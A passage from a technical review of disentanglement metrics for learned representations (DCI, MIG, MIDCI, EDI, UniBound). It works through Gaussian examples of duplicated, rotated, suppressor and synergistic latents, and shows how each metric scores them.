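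In *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues (2023) questioned whether the importances used in DCI show where all the information about a factor is. They trained an autoencoder with eight latents on synthetic vowels that have five factors: three resonance frequencies (formants), the pitch and the rate at which the pitch fades. In the boosted trees, each formant had at least 98% of its importance in a single latent. In a procedure they call latent decimation, Zhang and colleagues then removed the most important latent for a factor, retrained the probe on the others, and repeated this until one latent was left. If the importances had shown where all the information was, accuracy would have collapsed at the first removal. Instead, the factors remained fairly predictable, because the other latents also held information that the original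 probe had not used.

Their replacement, MIDCI, sets $R_{ij}=I(z_i;v_j)/H(v_j)$ and takes the entropies of both rows and columns. Unlike MED, it does not normalize the columns to sum to one, so a poorly encoded factor keeps a small weight. In their data, the latent with the highest importance for pitch has 51% of the total importance, but its mutual information with pitch is only 12% of the entropy of pitch. MED would scale the pitch column up to the same total as the formant columns, as DCI does when importances sum to one.

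Zhang and colleagues publish both matrices for this model, so one can cross the two fillings with the two summaries. These are plain averages over the five factors, computed from their rounded entries:

| Matrix filled with | Completeness (entropy) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree importance | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The usual comparison would be between DCI's completeness of 0.72 and MIG's 0.45. For this model, nearly all of the difference comes from how the table is filled, because summarizing the mutual information table with an entropy instead of the gap barely changes the score. In the examples above, the entries were fixed, so the difference came entirely from the summary. Separating the two effects for a given model requires computing at least one of the mixed combinations of filling and summary, which takes almost no extra work once both matrices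 exist.

To show that MIDCI is more reliable, Zhang and colleagues compared each matrix's ranking of the latents with the order in which decimation removed them. For models with 8, 16 and 32 latents, the ranking by mutual information was closer to that order on average. On image datasets the results were similar overall, but for complex factors such as rotation and azimuth the DCI ranking was sometimes closer. Decimation shows that importance can miss information held in other latents, but it is a weaker guide to the correct ranking because its order comes from the importances of a series of fitted probes.

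Julka and colleagues changed both parts at once. Their score, EDI (exclusivity disentanglement index), divides each latent's mutual information with a factor by the information that all the latents together carry about it, and estimates both with neural networks. It then summarises a row or column by its largest entry minus the root mean square of the others:

$$\text{exclusivity}(a_1,\dots,a_n)=a_{\max}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq\max}a_i^2}.$$

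This measure uses all the entries, unlike a gap, and penalises faint ones less heavily than entropy does. For the eleven-factor latents above, it gives 0.78 with ten faint side effects, 0.74 with one larger side effect, and 0.34 when two factors share the latent equally. When Julka and colleagues stored two factors in one latent, EDI's disentanglement score was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for DCI and 0.75 for Modularity. When they split a factor between two latents, EDI's completeness score was 0.57, compared with 0.68 for DCI.

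Julka and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign of better calibration. The scores should be lower in both cases, but the differences are modest, and a partly entangled representation has no exact target score. The comparison also doesn't show which change helped, because EDI differs from DCI both in how it fills the table and in how it summarizes it. Julka and colleagues list mutual information as a strength of existing measures and gaps as a weakness, and they approve of DCI's entropies. They don't test MED or MIDCI, which already combine mutual information with those entropies.

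## When several latents carry the same information

Suppose a model stores the same factor twice. The factor $v$ has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the latents are $z_1=v+e_1$ and $z_2=v+e_2$. The errors are normal with variance 0.25 and independent of each other and of $v$. The two latents are equally good, so any sensible measure will give them equal scores. But measures differ in what that score is and in whether it changes when the second latent is included.

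### Two noisy copies, step by step

Each latent has variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with the factor. The best prediction from one latent alone multiplies it by $1/1.25=0.80$ and explains a share $R^2=0.80$ of the factor's variance. For normal variables, this share determines the mutual information:

$$I(z_1;v)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2}=\tfrac12\log_2 5=1.16\text{ bits}.$$

When both latents are available, the best prediction uses their average because their errors partly cancel. The average equals the factor plus an error of variance 0.125, so it explains $1/1.125=0.89$ of the factor's variance. Together the latents carry $\tfrac12\log_2 9=1.58$ bits about the factor. The best prediction is 0.89 times the average, so each latent gets a weight of 0.44.

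The two single values sum to 2.32 bits, which is 0.74 more than the latents carry together. That excess is the mutual information between the latents. Their correlation is $1/1.25=0.80$, so $I(z_1;z_2)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-0.64}=0.74$ bits. All of this shared information concerns the factor, because the errors are independent.

Leave-one-out importance, the $R^2$ lost when a latent is removed, is 0.80 for a single latent. With two latents, it is only 0.09 for each, because removing one lowers $R^2$ from 0.89 to 0.80. The Shapley share averages what a latent adds when it comes first (0.80) and when it comes second (0.09), which gives 0.44. This equals the regression weight because every latent here has covariance 1 with the factor. Standardising the latents leaves the Shapley share unchanged but changes the weights, which become 0.89 with one latent and 0.50 with two.

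The same calculation works for any number of copies:

| Number of copies | Information in each (bits) | Information in all (bits) | Weight, or Shapley share of $R^2$ | Leave-one-out | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 2.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 2.68 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

### Full credit, shared credit and no credit

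Pairwise mutual information gives every copy full credit. This makes it the right measure for listing all the latents that reveal a factor, but its values cannot be added up. Shapley values divide a fixed total among the copies. Random forests do much the same, because a copy gets the split whenever the others are missing from a node's random subset of latents, and this evens out the credit over many trees. Leave-one-out importance gives almost no credit to any copy.

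Permutation importance falls roughly with the square of the number of copies, faster than the Shapley share. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) derived a formula for permutation importance with normal variables in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. If two standardised inputs each have correlation $\tau$ with the target and correlation $c$ with each other, each gets a weight of $\tau/(1+c)$ and a permutation importance of $2\tau^2/(1+c)^2$. A third input that is independent of both can then rank above them despite being less closely related to the target. With $\tau=0.6$ and $c=0.8$, each of the pair has an importance of 0.22, while an independent input with a correlation of 0.4 has 0.32.

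Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend removing the least important input, refitting, and recomputing all the importances before the next removal. In the Gaussian example, removing one copy restores the other's permutation importance from 0.49 to 1.60. This procedure works well for finding a small set of useful latents, but it does not produce a full latent-factor matrix, because it never restores the importance of the copies it removes first.

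Giving copies full rather than shared credit changes DCI's disentanglement, where rows with larger totals count for more, but not completeness, which depends only on the proportions within a column. With full credit, a model could look much less entangled just by repeating its best latent. For example, suppose there are three independent one-bit factors. One latent stores the first factor and scores 1, and another stores the other two equally and scores 0.37. Their average, weighted by row totals, is 0.58. If the model also has eight exact copies of the first latent, mutual information gives each copy a full bit of weight, and disentanglement rises to 0.89. With Shapley values, the nine identical latents share one bit, and the score stays at 0.58.

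### How the lasso chooses between copies

If two latents are exact copies, the lasso's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does its penalty, as long as the weights have the same sign. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.8 are therefore equally good solutions, and which one is returned depends on the algorithm. A common algorithm starts with all weights at zero and updates them in turn. It gives the whole weight to the first copy it updates. The remaining error then has a correlation of exactly $\alpha$ with the other copy, which is not enough to move that copy's weight from zero. Reordering the latents would change which one appears to encode the factor.

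*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that the lasso solution is unique with probability one when the inputs have a continuous joint distribution, so exact ties are a special case. With unlimited data, the lasso would give the two noisy latents above equal weights, because the problem is symmetric and has one solution.

In a finite sample, one latent will have a slightly higher correlation with the factor than the other, say by $\delta$. The lasso admits that latent first as the penalty comes down from a high value. The other latent enters only once the penalty has fallen by a further

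$$\frac{\delta}{1-c},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the latents. For a difference of 0.01, this gap is 0.05 when the latents have a correlation of 0.80, but 0.5 when they have a correlation of 0.98. The lasso will therefore usually keep both of the noisy copies at a small penalty, while an accident of sampling can eliminate one of two near-duplicates over a wide range of penalties.

Faletto and Bien (2022) prove this widely reported behaviour in *Cluster Stability Selection*, and they believe their proof is the first. In their setting, the target depends on a hidden variable and, slightly less strongly, on an observed one. The lasso is given the observed variable and two noisy copies of the hidden one. As the sample grows and the noise shrinks, the lasso almost always selects one of the copies first, with each equally likely, and then the observed variable. The noise has to shrink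 at a particular rate, so the theorem does not cover copies with a fixed error variance of 0.25.

Refitting on different samples reveals the instability but does not remove it. Stability selection, for instance, fits the lasso to many random halves of the data and ranks inputs by how often the lasso selects them. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 samples with ten noisy copies of an important hidden variable, ten inputs with weaker effects and 80 irrelevant ones. The lasso's selections were divided among the copies, so it selected each copy less often than many of the weaker inputs, although any one copy would have been the better predictor.

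The omitted latents may also matter in their own right. *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes* (2015) notes that the lasso keeps a single variable from a highly correlated set even if the others are true signals. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) adds that an irrelevant variable can be hard to tell apart from the relevant ones it correlates with. It also distinguishes selecting all the correlated variables that help with prediction from selecting only a subset to avoid redundancy. A latent-factor matrix needs all of them, because a zero should mean that the latent is unrelated to the factor.

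The elastic net serves this aim better. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, found that it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated predictors together. It adds a penalty on the squared weights, which is smallest when copies share the weight equally. Breheny points out in his course notes on high-dimensional data that exact copies always get equal weights.

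### What duplicates do to the scores

Carbonneau and colleagues tested the scores on eight latents that contained either two exact copies of each of four factors or four exact copies of each of two. In a further test, the factors were four angles, and the latents stored the sine and cosine of each:

| Score | Two copies | Four copies | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
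| DCI disentanglement, forest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, forest | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| SAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JEMMIG, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| DCIMIG | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the lasso, completeness is perfect for both sets of copies because the probe uses one copy and drops the rest, so the score describes the probe's solution rather than the representation. With the forest, completeness falls as the number of copies rises. With eight latents in total, an exactly even split among the copies would give 0.67 for two copies and 0.33 for four, so the forest divided importance almost equally.

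MIG and SAP are zero for any number of exact copies because the two best latents always tie. They therefore detect the redundancy but do not measure how much there is. JEMMIG has the same limitation, while the copies do not affect DCIMIG.

### An angle in two latents

The forest's completeness is 0.7 both for two copies and for a sine and cosine, even though removing one copy loses no information and the sine and cosine are both needed.

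The lasso again gives a completeness of 1.0, this time because a linear probe can use only the sine. SAP is 0.6 for the same reason, matching the 61% of the angle's variance that the sine explains. Both linear measures therefore give fairly high compactness scores to a representation that spreads each angle over two latents.

Conditional mutual information distinguishes the two cases. For the twelve azimuths used earlier, the sine and cosine carry 2.58 bits each and 3.58 bits together, so each adds one bit to the other, whereas an exact copy would add nothing. The sine and cosine do overlap, since their separate values sum to 5.17 bits, more than they carry together, but both are needed to get the full 3.58 bits.

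Redundancy matters to the dispute over whether completeness is desirable. Ridgeway and Mozer accept that a compact representation is easier to interpret, but they would leave compactness out of the definition of disentanglement. One reason is that an angle stored as one number jumps when it wraps around. They also argue that forcing a network to find a minimal code restricts the possible solutions so much that training may get stuck, while redundancy allows many equivalent solutions.

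Carbonneau and colleagues also consider disentanglement more important in practice, because many factors of interest are not single quantities. A light source has a position, direction, colour, shape, size and intensity, and even experts cannot list all the properties of a speaker's voice. Requiring one latent per factor makes sense only after someone has broken such factors into their parts.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues take a middle position. They describe rectangles of length $x$ and width $y$ by four latents, $x$, $x^2$, $y$ and $y^3$, two for each factor. They would accept this representation because it contains a subset, such as $x$ and $y$, that is both disentangled and complete. An angle encoded by its sine and cosine has no such subset, so this sensible encoding still fails their requirement.

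Completeness seems most useful when someone wants to edit a factor by changing latents. If a model stores an object's size twice, changing one copy leaves the other with the old value, so they need to know about both. Redundancy does little harm to prediction and can improve it, as with the noisy copies.

### More latents than factors

If every factor is present and there are exactly as many latents as factors, perfect disentanglement implies perfect completeness. A perfectly disentangled representation can be incomplete only when there are more latents than factors. Joshi and colleagues studied this case by increasing the number of latents per factor while keeping the factors independent.

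All the measures in Joshi and colleagues' main comparison remained stable when each latent was a rescaled copy of one factor. These measures were DCI disentanglement, the variance a regression explains, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different latent to maximise the average correlation. The result does not extend to MIG, which is zero for exact copies. It should not extend to completeness either. Joshi and colleagues require that a measure not change when a model represents the same factors with more latents, but completeness is meant to fall when a factor is spread over more latents.

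They also gave each factor its own group of latents, none of which determined the factor alone. Groups of two held the sine and cosine of the factor. For larger groups, they cut the factor's range into intervals, with one latent active in each. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 at every group size, because the probe could combine the latents within a group and no latent encoded two factors. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor with only one latent. The scores based on mutual information also fell.

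A latent can have a leave-one-out score of zero without having a copy, as the interval code also shows. Suppose each of ten latents is active only when an object's position lies in its own tenth of the range. Each carries 0.47 bits about position, and all ten together carry 3.32 bits. Exactly one latent is always active, so the state of any latent can be worked out from the other nine. Each latent's leave-one-out importance is therefore zero, although no two are copies. Each latent's Shapley share is 0.33 bits.

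### Scoring groups of latents

When a group of latents encodes a factor, one can score the group as a whole. Dang-Nhu's *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* does this for image models that divide their latents into slots, each meant to hold one object. It sums the importances within each block of the latent-factor matrix, then applies DCI's entropies to the smaller matrix. Ordinary DCI is the special case in which every latent and every factor is its own group. Grouping each angle's sine and cosine would raise the forest's completeness for the angles from 0.7 to about 1.

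Adding up the scores of individual latents gives the group's total only if credit for the shared information is divided correctly. For the two noisy copies, the Shapley values are 0.79 bits each and add up to the correct 1.58. Pairwise mutual information adds up to 2.32 bits, which is too high, so one would have to estimate the group's joint information directly. Leave-one-out importances add up to a drop in $R^2$ of 0.18, but removing both latents would lower $R^2$ by 0.89.

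The main drawback is that someone must supply the groups. Slots come from the model's design, but their order can vary from image to image, so Dang-Nhu has to alternate between fitting the probe and reordering the slots. Most models have no such structure. Choosing the groups from the same matrix used for scoring would inflate completeness, because latents that look important for a factor by chance would end up in that factor's group.

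### Clustering correlated latents first

Clustering groups the latents without using the factors. Faletto and Bien count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster, so selections split among its members are counted together. They then replace the cluster with a weighted average of its members. The best weights are inversely proportional to each member's error variance. For the two noisy copies, these weights give the plain average, which retains all 1.58 bits. An older approach keeps only the member most correlated with the target, which here would retain 1.16 bits.

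Averaging assumes that the latents in a cluster are noisy versions of one quantity. The earlier pair $z_1=v+e$ and $z_2=e$, where $e$ is the effect of lighting, violates this assumption. If $v$ and $e$ have equal variance, the latents correlate at 0.71 and might well be clustered together. Their difference gives the position exactly, but their average explains only 20% of the position's variance, less than the 50% that $z_1$ explains alone. Clustering by correlation also misses some groups, including the sine and cosine, whose correlation is zero. Mutual information between latents would reveal that pair, since they share 1.58 bits in the twelve-angle example.

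### Conditioning on the other latents

Conditional mutual information doesn't require grouping the latents, but it does require choosing what to condition on. Conditioning on all the other latents has the same weakness as leave-one-out importance and gives every exact copy a score of zero. A common compromise is to pick the most informative latent first, then repeatedly pick the one that adds the most information to those already chosen. This would give the two noisy copies 1.16 and 0.42 bits, but which copy gets the higher score is as arbitrary as the lasso's selection. The 0.42 bits may also include synergy, and separating that out requires a partial information decomposition.

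The larger obstacle is estimating the conditional information. With ten bins per variable, a table for one latent and one factor has 100 cells. Conditioning on one other latent requires 1,000 cells, and conditioning on nine others requires 100 billion. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that estimates for several latents at once become unreliable when there are too few samples for the number of dimensions. One can instead compare the losses of probes fitted with and without the latent. This is feasible with ten latents, but it requires choosing a probe, which mutual information was meant to avoid. The difference between the two losses is also no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the conditional information.

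## When one latent mixes several factors

A latent may depend on several factors at once, unlike a duplicated latent, which depends on only one. Feature importance and mutual information can then identify different latents as mixed. Both can also give a score of zero to a representation that determines every factor exactly.

### Rotation

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be independent normal factors with variance 1, and let the latents be their scaled sum and difference:

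$$z_1=\frac{v_1+v_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{v_1-v_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The latents are the two factors rotated by 45°, apart from a reflection. Each latent explains half the variance of each factor, so every latent-factor pair has $\tfrac12\log_2 2=0.5$ bits of mutual information. A linear probe recovers both factors with zero error, as $v_1=(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, so all four weights have a magnitude of 0.71. Disentanglement, completeness and MIG are all zero because the four entries are equal in both the matrix of weight magnitudes and the matrix of mutual information.

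The mutual information matrix would be the same for a much worse representation. If $z_2$ were a copy of $z_1$, all four entries would still be 0.5 bits, but the latents together would explain only half of each factor's variance. The difference would appear only in the probe's error or the joint information.

Smaller rotations separate the ways of filling the matrix. With $z_1=v_1\cos\theta+v_2\sin\theta$ and $z_2=v_2\cos\theta-v_1\sin\theta$, DCI's disentanglement formula gives:

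| Angle $\theta$ | Filled with linear weights | Filled with variance explained | Filled with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 30° | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two latents are rotated 15° from the factors, they look mostly mixed or mostly clean depending on which importance measure is used. At a rotation of $\theta$, each latent's smaller regression weight is $\tan\theta$ times its larger one, and the ratio of variance explained is smaller still, at $\tan^2\theta$. Mutual information exaggerates the contrast further, because the information between a latent and its main factor grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches zero.

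### Suppression

In the earlier lighting example, $z_1=v+e$ mixes an object's position $v$ with a lighting error $e$, and $z_2=e$ contains only that error. Statisticians call $z_2$ a suppressor, a variable that is unrelated to the target but helps predict it.

If $v$ and $e$ are independent with variance 1, the standardised weights for position are 1.41 on $z_1$ and −1 on $z_2$. Alone, $z_1$ explains half of the variance in position and $z_2$ explains none, but together they explain all of it. The Shapley shares of $R^2$ are therefore 0.75 for $z_1$ (the average of 0.5 and 1) and 0.25 for $z_2$ (the average of 0 and 0.5). The lasso gives $z_2$, the suppressor, no weight when the penalty $\alpha$ is above 0.29. A penalty chosen by validation error would be far lower on such clean data, so $z_2$ would normally get a weight.

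The consequences for a disentanglement score appear when lighting is also one of the measured factors:

| Measure | $v+e$, for position | $v+e$, for lighting | $e$, for position | $e$, for lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Size of the standardised weight | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out drop in $R^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley share of $R^2$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

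The weights rank the two latents in the wrong order. DCI would give the latent that mixes position and lighting a perfect disentanglement score of 1, because only the probe for position uses it. The latent that contains only lighting would score 0, because both probes use it. Leave-one-out importance produces the same wrong order, and Shapley values rate the two latents as equally mixed. Mutual information correctly identifies the mixed latent.

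### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why this happens with brain recordings. Researchers often train a classifier to tell two experimental conditions apart, then treat the channels with large weights as the place where the brain responds to the condition. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

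In one example, the two conditions differ in their average signal on one channel but not on another, and noise affects both channels. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The output of this two-channel classifier has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, from an activation pattern, which is how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and cancel the noise at once, and a single weight does not show which of these it is for. To convert one into the other, let $\hat v=w^\top z$ be a linear probe's prediction, with all variables centred on zero, and suppose that the latents follow

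$$z=a\,\hat v+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat v$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat v$ and averaging removes the noise term and gives

$$a=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z,\hat v)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)}=\frac{\Sigma_z w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)},$$

where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance matrix of the latents. For several factors at once, the formula becomes $A=\Sigma_z W\Sigma_{\hat v}^{-1}$. In the lighting example, the filter for position is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$. The pattern for lighting is $(1,1)$, so the two patterns together correctly show $z_1$ as mixed and $z_2$ as pure.

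The result is unique if the probe is linear and, with several factors, no prediction is a weighted sum of the others. The noise must also be uncorrelated with the predictions, but it can still depend on them, so the pattern can miss a curved relationship entirely, as it would for the cosine of an azimuth. The pattern describes what the probe extracted, so it is misleading if the probe's predictions track something other than the factor.

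For a single factor and an ordinary least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each latent and the factor, which can be computed without fitting a probe. The conversion therefore replaces a conditional measure with a marginal, purely linear one. The rotated latents still show complete mixing after the conversion, because they are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which makes their patterns proportional to their filters.

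Brain-imaging researchers still use the conversion. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a kernel regression that predicts behaviour from connections between brain regions.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) extended the argument beyond linear weights. It defines a feature as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target, and reports that many popular methods for explaining models perform poorly by this standard when suppressors are present. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived exact formulas for a two-feature problem. Permutation importance assigns importance to the suppressor whenever the noise in the two features is correlated,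 while activation patterns never do. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have the largest weight.

Wilming and colleagues also found that Shapley shares of $R^2$ give the suppressor exactly zero if one reuses the full model's weights instead of refitting the model for each subset. (With refitting, their formula gives the suppressor a negative share, but only because they scale the weights to unit length. Least-squares weights give it a positive share, like the 0.25 above.) The version without refitting multiplies each standardised weight by the latent's correlation with the factor. For the two latents above, this gives 1 and 0 for position, and 0 and 1 for lighting. The suppressor gets zero, as intended, but the matrix now looks perfectly disentangled even though $z_1$ depends on both factors. A measure that gives suppressors zero importance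 can therefore still fail to detect mixed latents.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor in the real world may have no effect on the target, so an explanation that recommends doing so is misleading. This is a good reason not to infer where a factor is encoded from a probe's weights.

### Exclusive-or

Let two latents be independent fair bits, and let the factor record whether they differ, as with the coins earlier. All the information about the factor is then synergy, and the methods for measuring importance divide sharply:

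| Measure | Score for each bit |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 |
| Linear weight | 0 |
| Trees with a single split | 0 |
| Shapley value of information | 0.5 bits |
| Leave-one-out, with cross-entropy loss | 1 bit |
| Permutation, for a perfect probe | error rate rises from 0% to 50% |

The last three depend on a probe that has learned the relationship, and ordinary decision trees can fail to learn it. A tree chooses each split by how much it immediately reduces impurity. At the root, splitting on either bit leaves both branches evenly divided between the two factor values, so impurity does not fall. An irrelevant latent does equally well, and in a finite sample it will often do better by chance, especially if it is continuous. A rule that stops growth when no split reduces impurity enough would stop the tree at the root. If the tree does split on one of the bits, splitting on the other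 removes all the remaining uncertainty, so the second bit receives all the importance.

Choosing latents at random avoids this problem but requires deep trees. Suppose we add eight irrelevant latents. By the theorem of Louppe and colleagues, totally randomised trees of full depth assign each of the two relevant latents an importance of half a bit. Trees of depth three assign each only 0.03 bits, because both relevant latents must be among the first three on a path before either can reduce the uncertainty.

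Joshi and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure. They removed the latent for a factor that was a joint function of two others, as voltage is of current and resistance, and kept the latents for the other factors. The remaining latents still determined the missing factor, but the nonlinear probe did not learn the relationship from about 1,000 samples, so the scores fell.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

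Williams and Beer's partial information decomposition separates the kinds of information that these measures combine. It divides what two latents reveal about a factor into a part unique to each latent ($U_1$ and $U_2$), a redundant part ($\text{Red}$) and a synergistic part ($\text{Syn}$). These satisfy

$$I(z_1;v)=U_1+\text{Red},\qquad I(z_2;v)=U_2+\text{Red},$$

$$I(z_1,z_2;v)=U_1+U_2+\text{Red}+\text{Syn}.$$

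It follows that $I(z_1;v\mid z_2)=U_1+\text{Syn}$. Mutual information includes a latent's unique and redundant information, whereas conditional mutual information includes its unique and synergistic information. For two latents, the Shapley value of $z_1$ is $U_1+\tfrac12(\text{Red}+\text{Syn})$. The rotation, the suppressor and the exclusive-or all involve synergy, so pairwise mutual information understates the information the latents jointly carry about $v$.

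There are four unknown parts but only three equations, so the decomposition needs a definition of at least one part, and researchers do not agree on one. If a factor consists of both coins, it has four equally likely values, and each coin provides one bit about it. Williams and Beer take the smaller of the two latents' amounts of information about each factor value, and define redundancy as the average of these minimums. Here both amounts are always one bit, so redundancy is one bit and neither coin has any unique information. This seems wrong, because the coins are independent and reveal different things. Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) use a definition that gives each coin one unique bit and no redundancy.

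Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid choosing a definition. Since no part can be negative, the three equations limit how large or small each part can be. For the coins, the limits are:

| Factor | Unique to the first coin | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The first coin, with $z_2$ a copy of it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
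| Whether the coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of heads | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Both coins | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The limits settle the simplest cases exactly, but for the factor made of both coins they allow every answer in dispute.

To score a representation, Tokui and Sato compare each latent $z_i$ with all the others taken together, $z_{-i}$. Their score, UniBound, averages the lower limit on unique information over the factors, using the best latent for each:

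$$\text{UniBound}=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(v_j)}\max_i\Big[I(z_i;v_j)-I(z_{-i};v_j)\Big]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. MIG subtracts only the information in the second-best latent, so it can miss information that is spread over many.

They demonstrate this by damaging a good representation. To add redundancy, they append rotated, noisy copies of the original latents. In their worked example with five normal factors, each appended latent explains at most 36% of the variance of any factor, but the appended latents together determine all five factors as the noise becomes negligible. MIG falls by only about a tenth, while UniBound falls to zero. To add synergy, they add noise to the original latents and store the same noise in extra latents, which is suppression on a larger scale. Subtracting the noise recovers the original latents, but MIG and UniBound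 both fall sharply by the same amount.

Tokui and Sato then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with six latents, on dSprites and a set of rendered 3D shapes. They estimated the joint information by extending Chen and colleagues' bin-free method to several latents. UniBound mostly followed the other scores, but FactorVAE, which penalises dependence among the latents, was an exception. On dSprites it had a higher MIG than the β-VAE but a low UniBound, and the estimated limits showed a lot of redundancy. Pairs of its latents shared little information, but the other latents together repeated much of what each one carried. The β-TCVAE separated position and size but encoded rotation synergistically. Tokui and Sato suggest this may be because the dataset assigns each shape's 0° orientation arbitrarily, which makes rotation hard to define without knowing the shape.

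These comparisons are less firm than the worked example. Tokui and Sato trained each model eight times and kept the best half of the runs for each score separately, so FactorVAE's high MIG and low UniBound may come from different runs. In a model with thousands of latents, the other latents together will nearly always determine a factor at least as well as any single latent does, so UniBound will be close to zero whether or not one latent stands out.

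### Mixing by degrees

Trained models are unlikely to match any of these examples exactly, so it matters how the scores behave under partial mixing. When Carbonneau and colleagues mixed each of eight factors with its neighbour, most scores based on probes or mutual information declined as the neighbour's share $\alpha$ rose from 0 to ½, but scores based on holding a factor fixed did not. One of them, Z-diff, takes pairs of inputs that share the value of one factor and trains a classifier to identify that factor from how much each latent differs within the pairs. Its score stayed perfect even at equal mixing because each factor still had its own recognisable pair of latents.

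The distinction between filters and patterns matters here too. Each latent mixes only two factors, but recovering any one factor takes all eight latents. The size of a least-squares probe's weights is multiplied by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ from one latent to the next around the ring. At $\alpha=0.4$ this ratio is 0.67, so the weights decline slowly. Filling the matrix with these weights gives a disentanglement of 0.16, while filling it with the actual mixing proportions, 0.6 and 0.4, gives 0.68. As $\alpha$ approaches ½, the weights become equal in size and the least-squares score approaches zero. Carbonneau and colleagues found that DCI stayed above zero, presumably because the lasso's penalty and the forest's bias toward strong latents suppress the smaller contributions.

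They also describe the factors as fully recoverable throughout, but this is not true at exactly $\alpha=½$. With an even number of factors, the alternating sum of the latents is then zero for every input, so one of the eight dimensions is lost and a linear probe can explain at most 7/8 of each factor's variance. Scores at that point therefore reflect some loss of information as well as mixing.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, wrote several maps from factors to latents by hand and compared existing scores with new ones. One of the new scores holds a factor fixed and measures how much its latent varies as the other factors change. In a disentangled representation the latent would not vary at all, and the score would be 1:

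| Map | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI informativeness | Variance-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Another mixture, labelled "entanglement" | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Random latents | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

MIG and DCI rank both mixtures above noise. The variance-based score barely distinguishes the rotation from noise and gives the other mixture a nearly perfect score, although by DCI it is the more mixed of the two. Zhang and Sugiyama guarantee only that a perfect score means perfect disentanglement, and they note that their measures can rank imperfect representations differently. Scores between the extremes have no agreed meaning, so 0.80 on this scale should not be compared with 0.40 on DCI's.

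Adding latents can make a mixed representation look more disentangled. Joshi and colleagues encoded five factors in increasing numbers of latents, each a different weighted sum of all five. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. They count this as a false positive because every latent was still a mixture.

Chance alignment probably explains much of the rise. If the mixtures point in random directions, the latent closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.7 with that factor when there are seven or eight latents, and about 0.9 when there are fifty. A probe can rely on these few latents, and DCI weights each latent by its importance, so the unused mixtures barely affect the score. The score of 0.80 therefore describes the latents that the probe uses fairly well, but not a latent picked at random.

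Joshi and colleagues control the amount of mixing through the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which a matrix stretches its input. They incorrectly state that a ratio of 1 means no mixing. A rotation stretches nothing, so its ratio is 1 at any angle, including 45°. The condition number measures how hard a mixture is to undo when there is noise, not how many factors each latent depends on.

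### Should rotation count as a fault?

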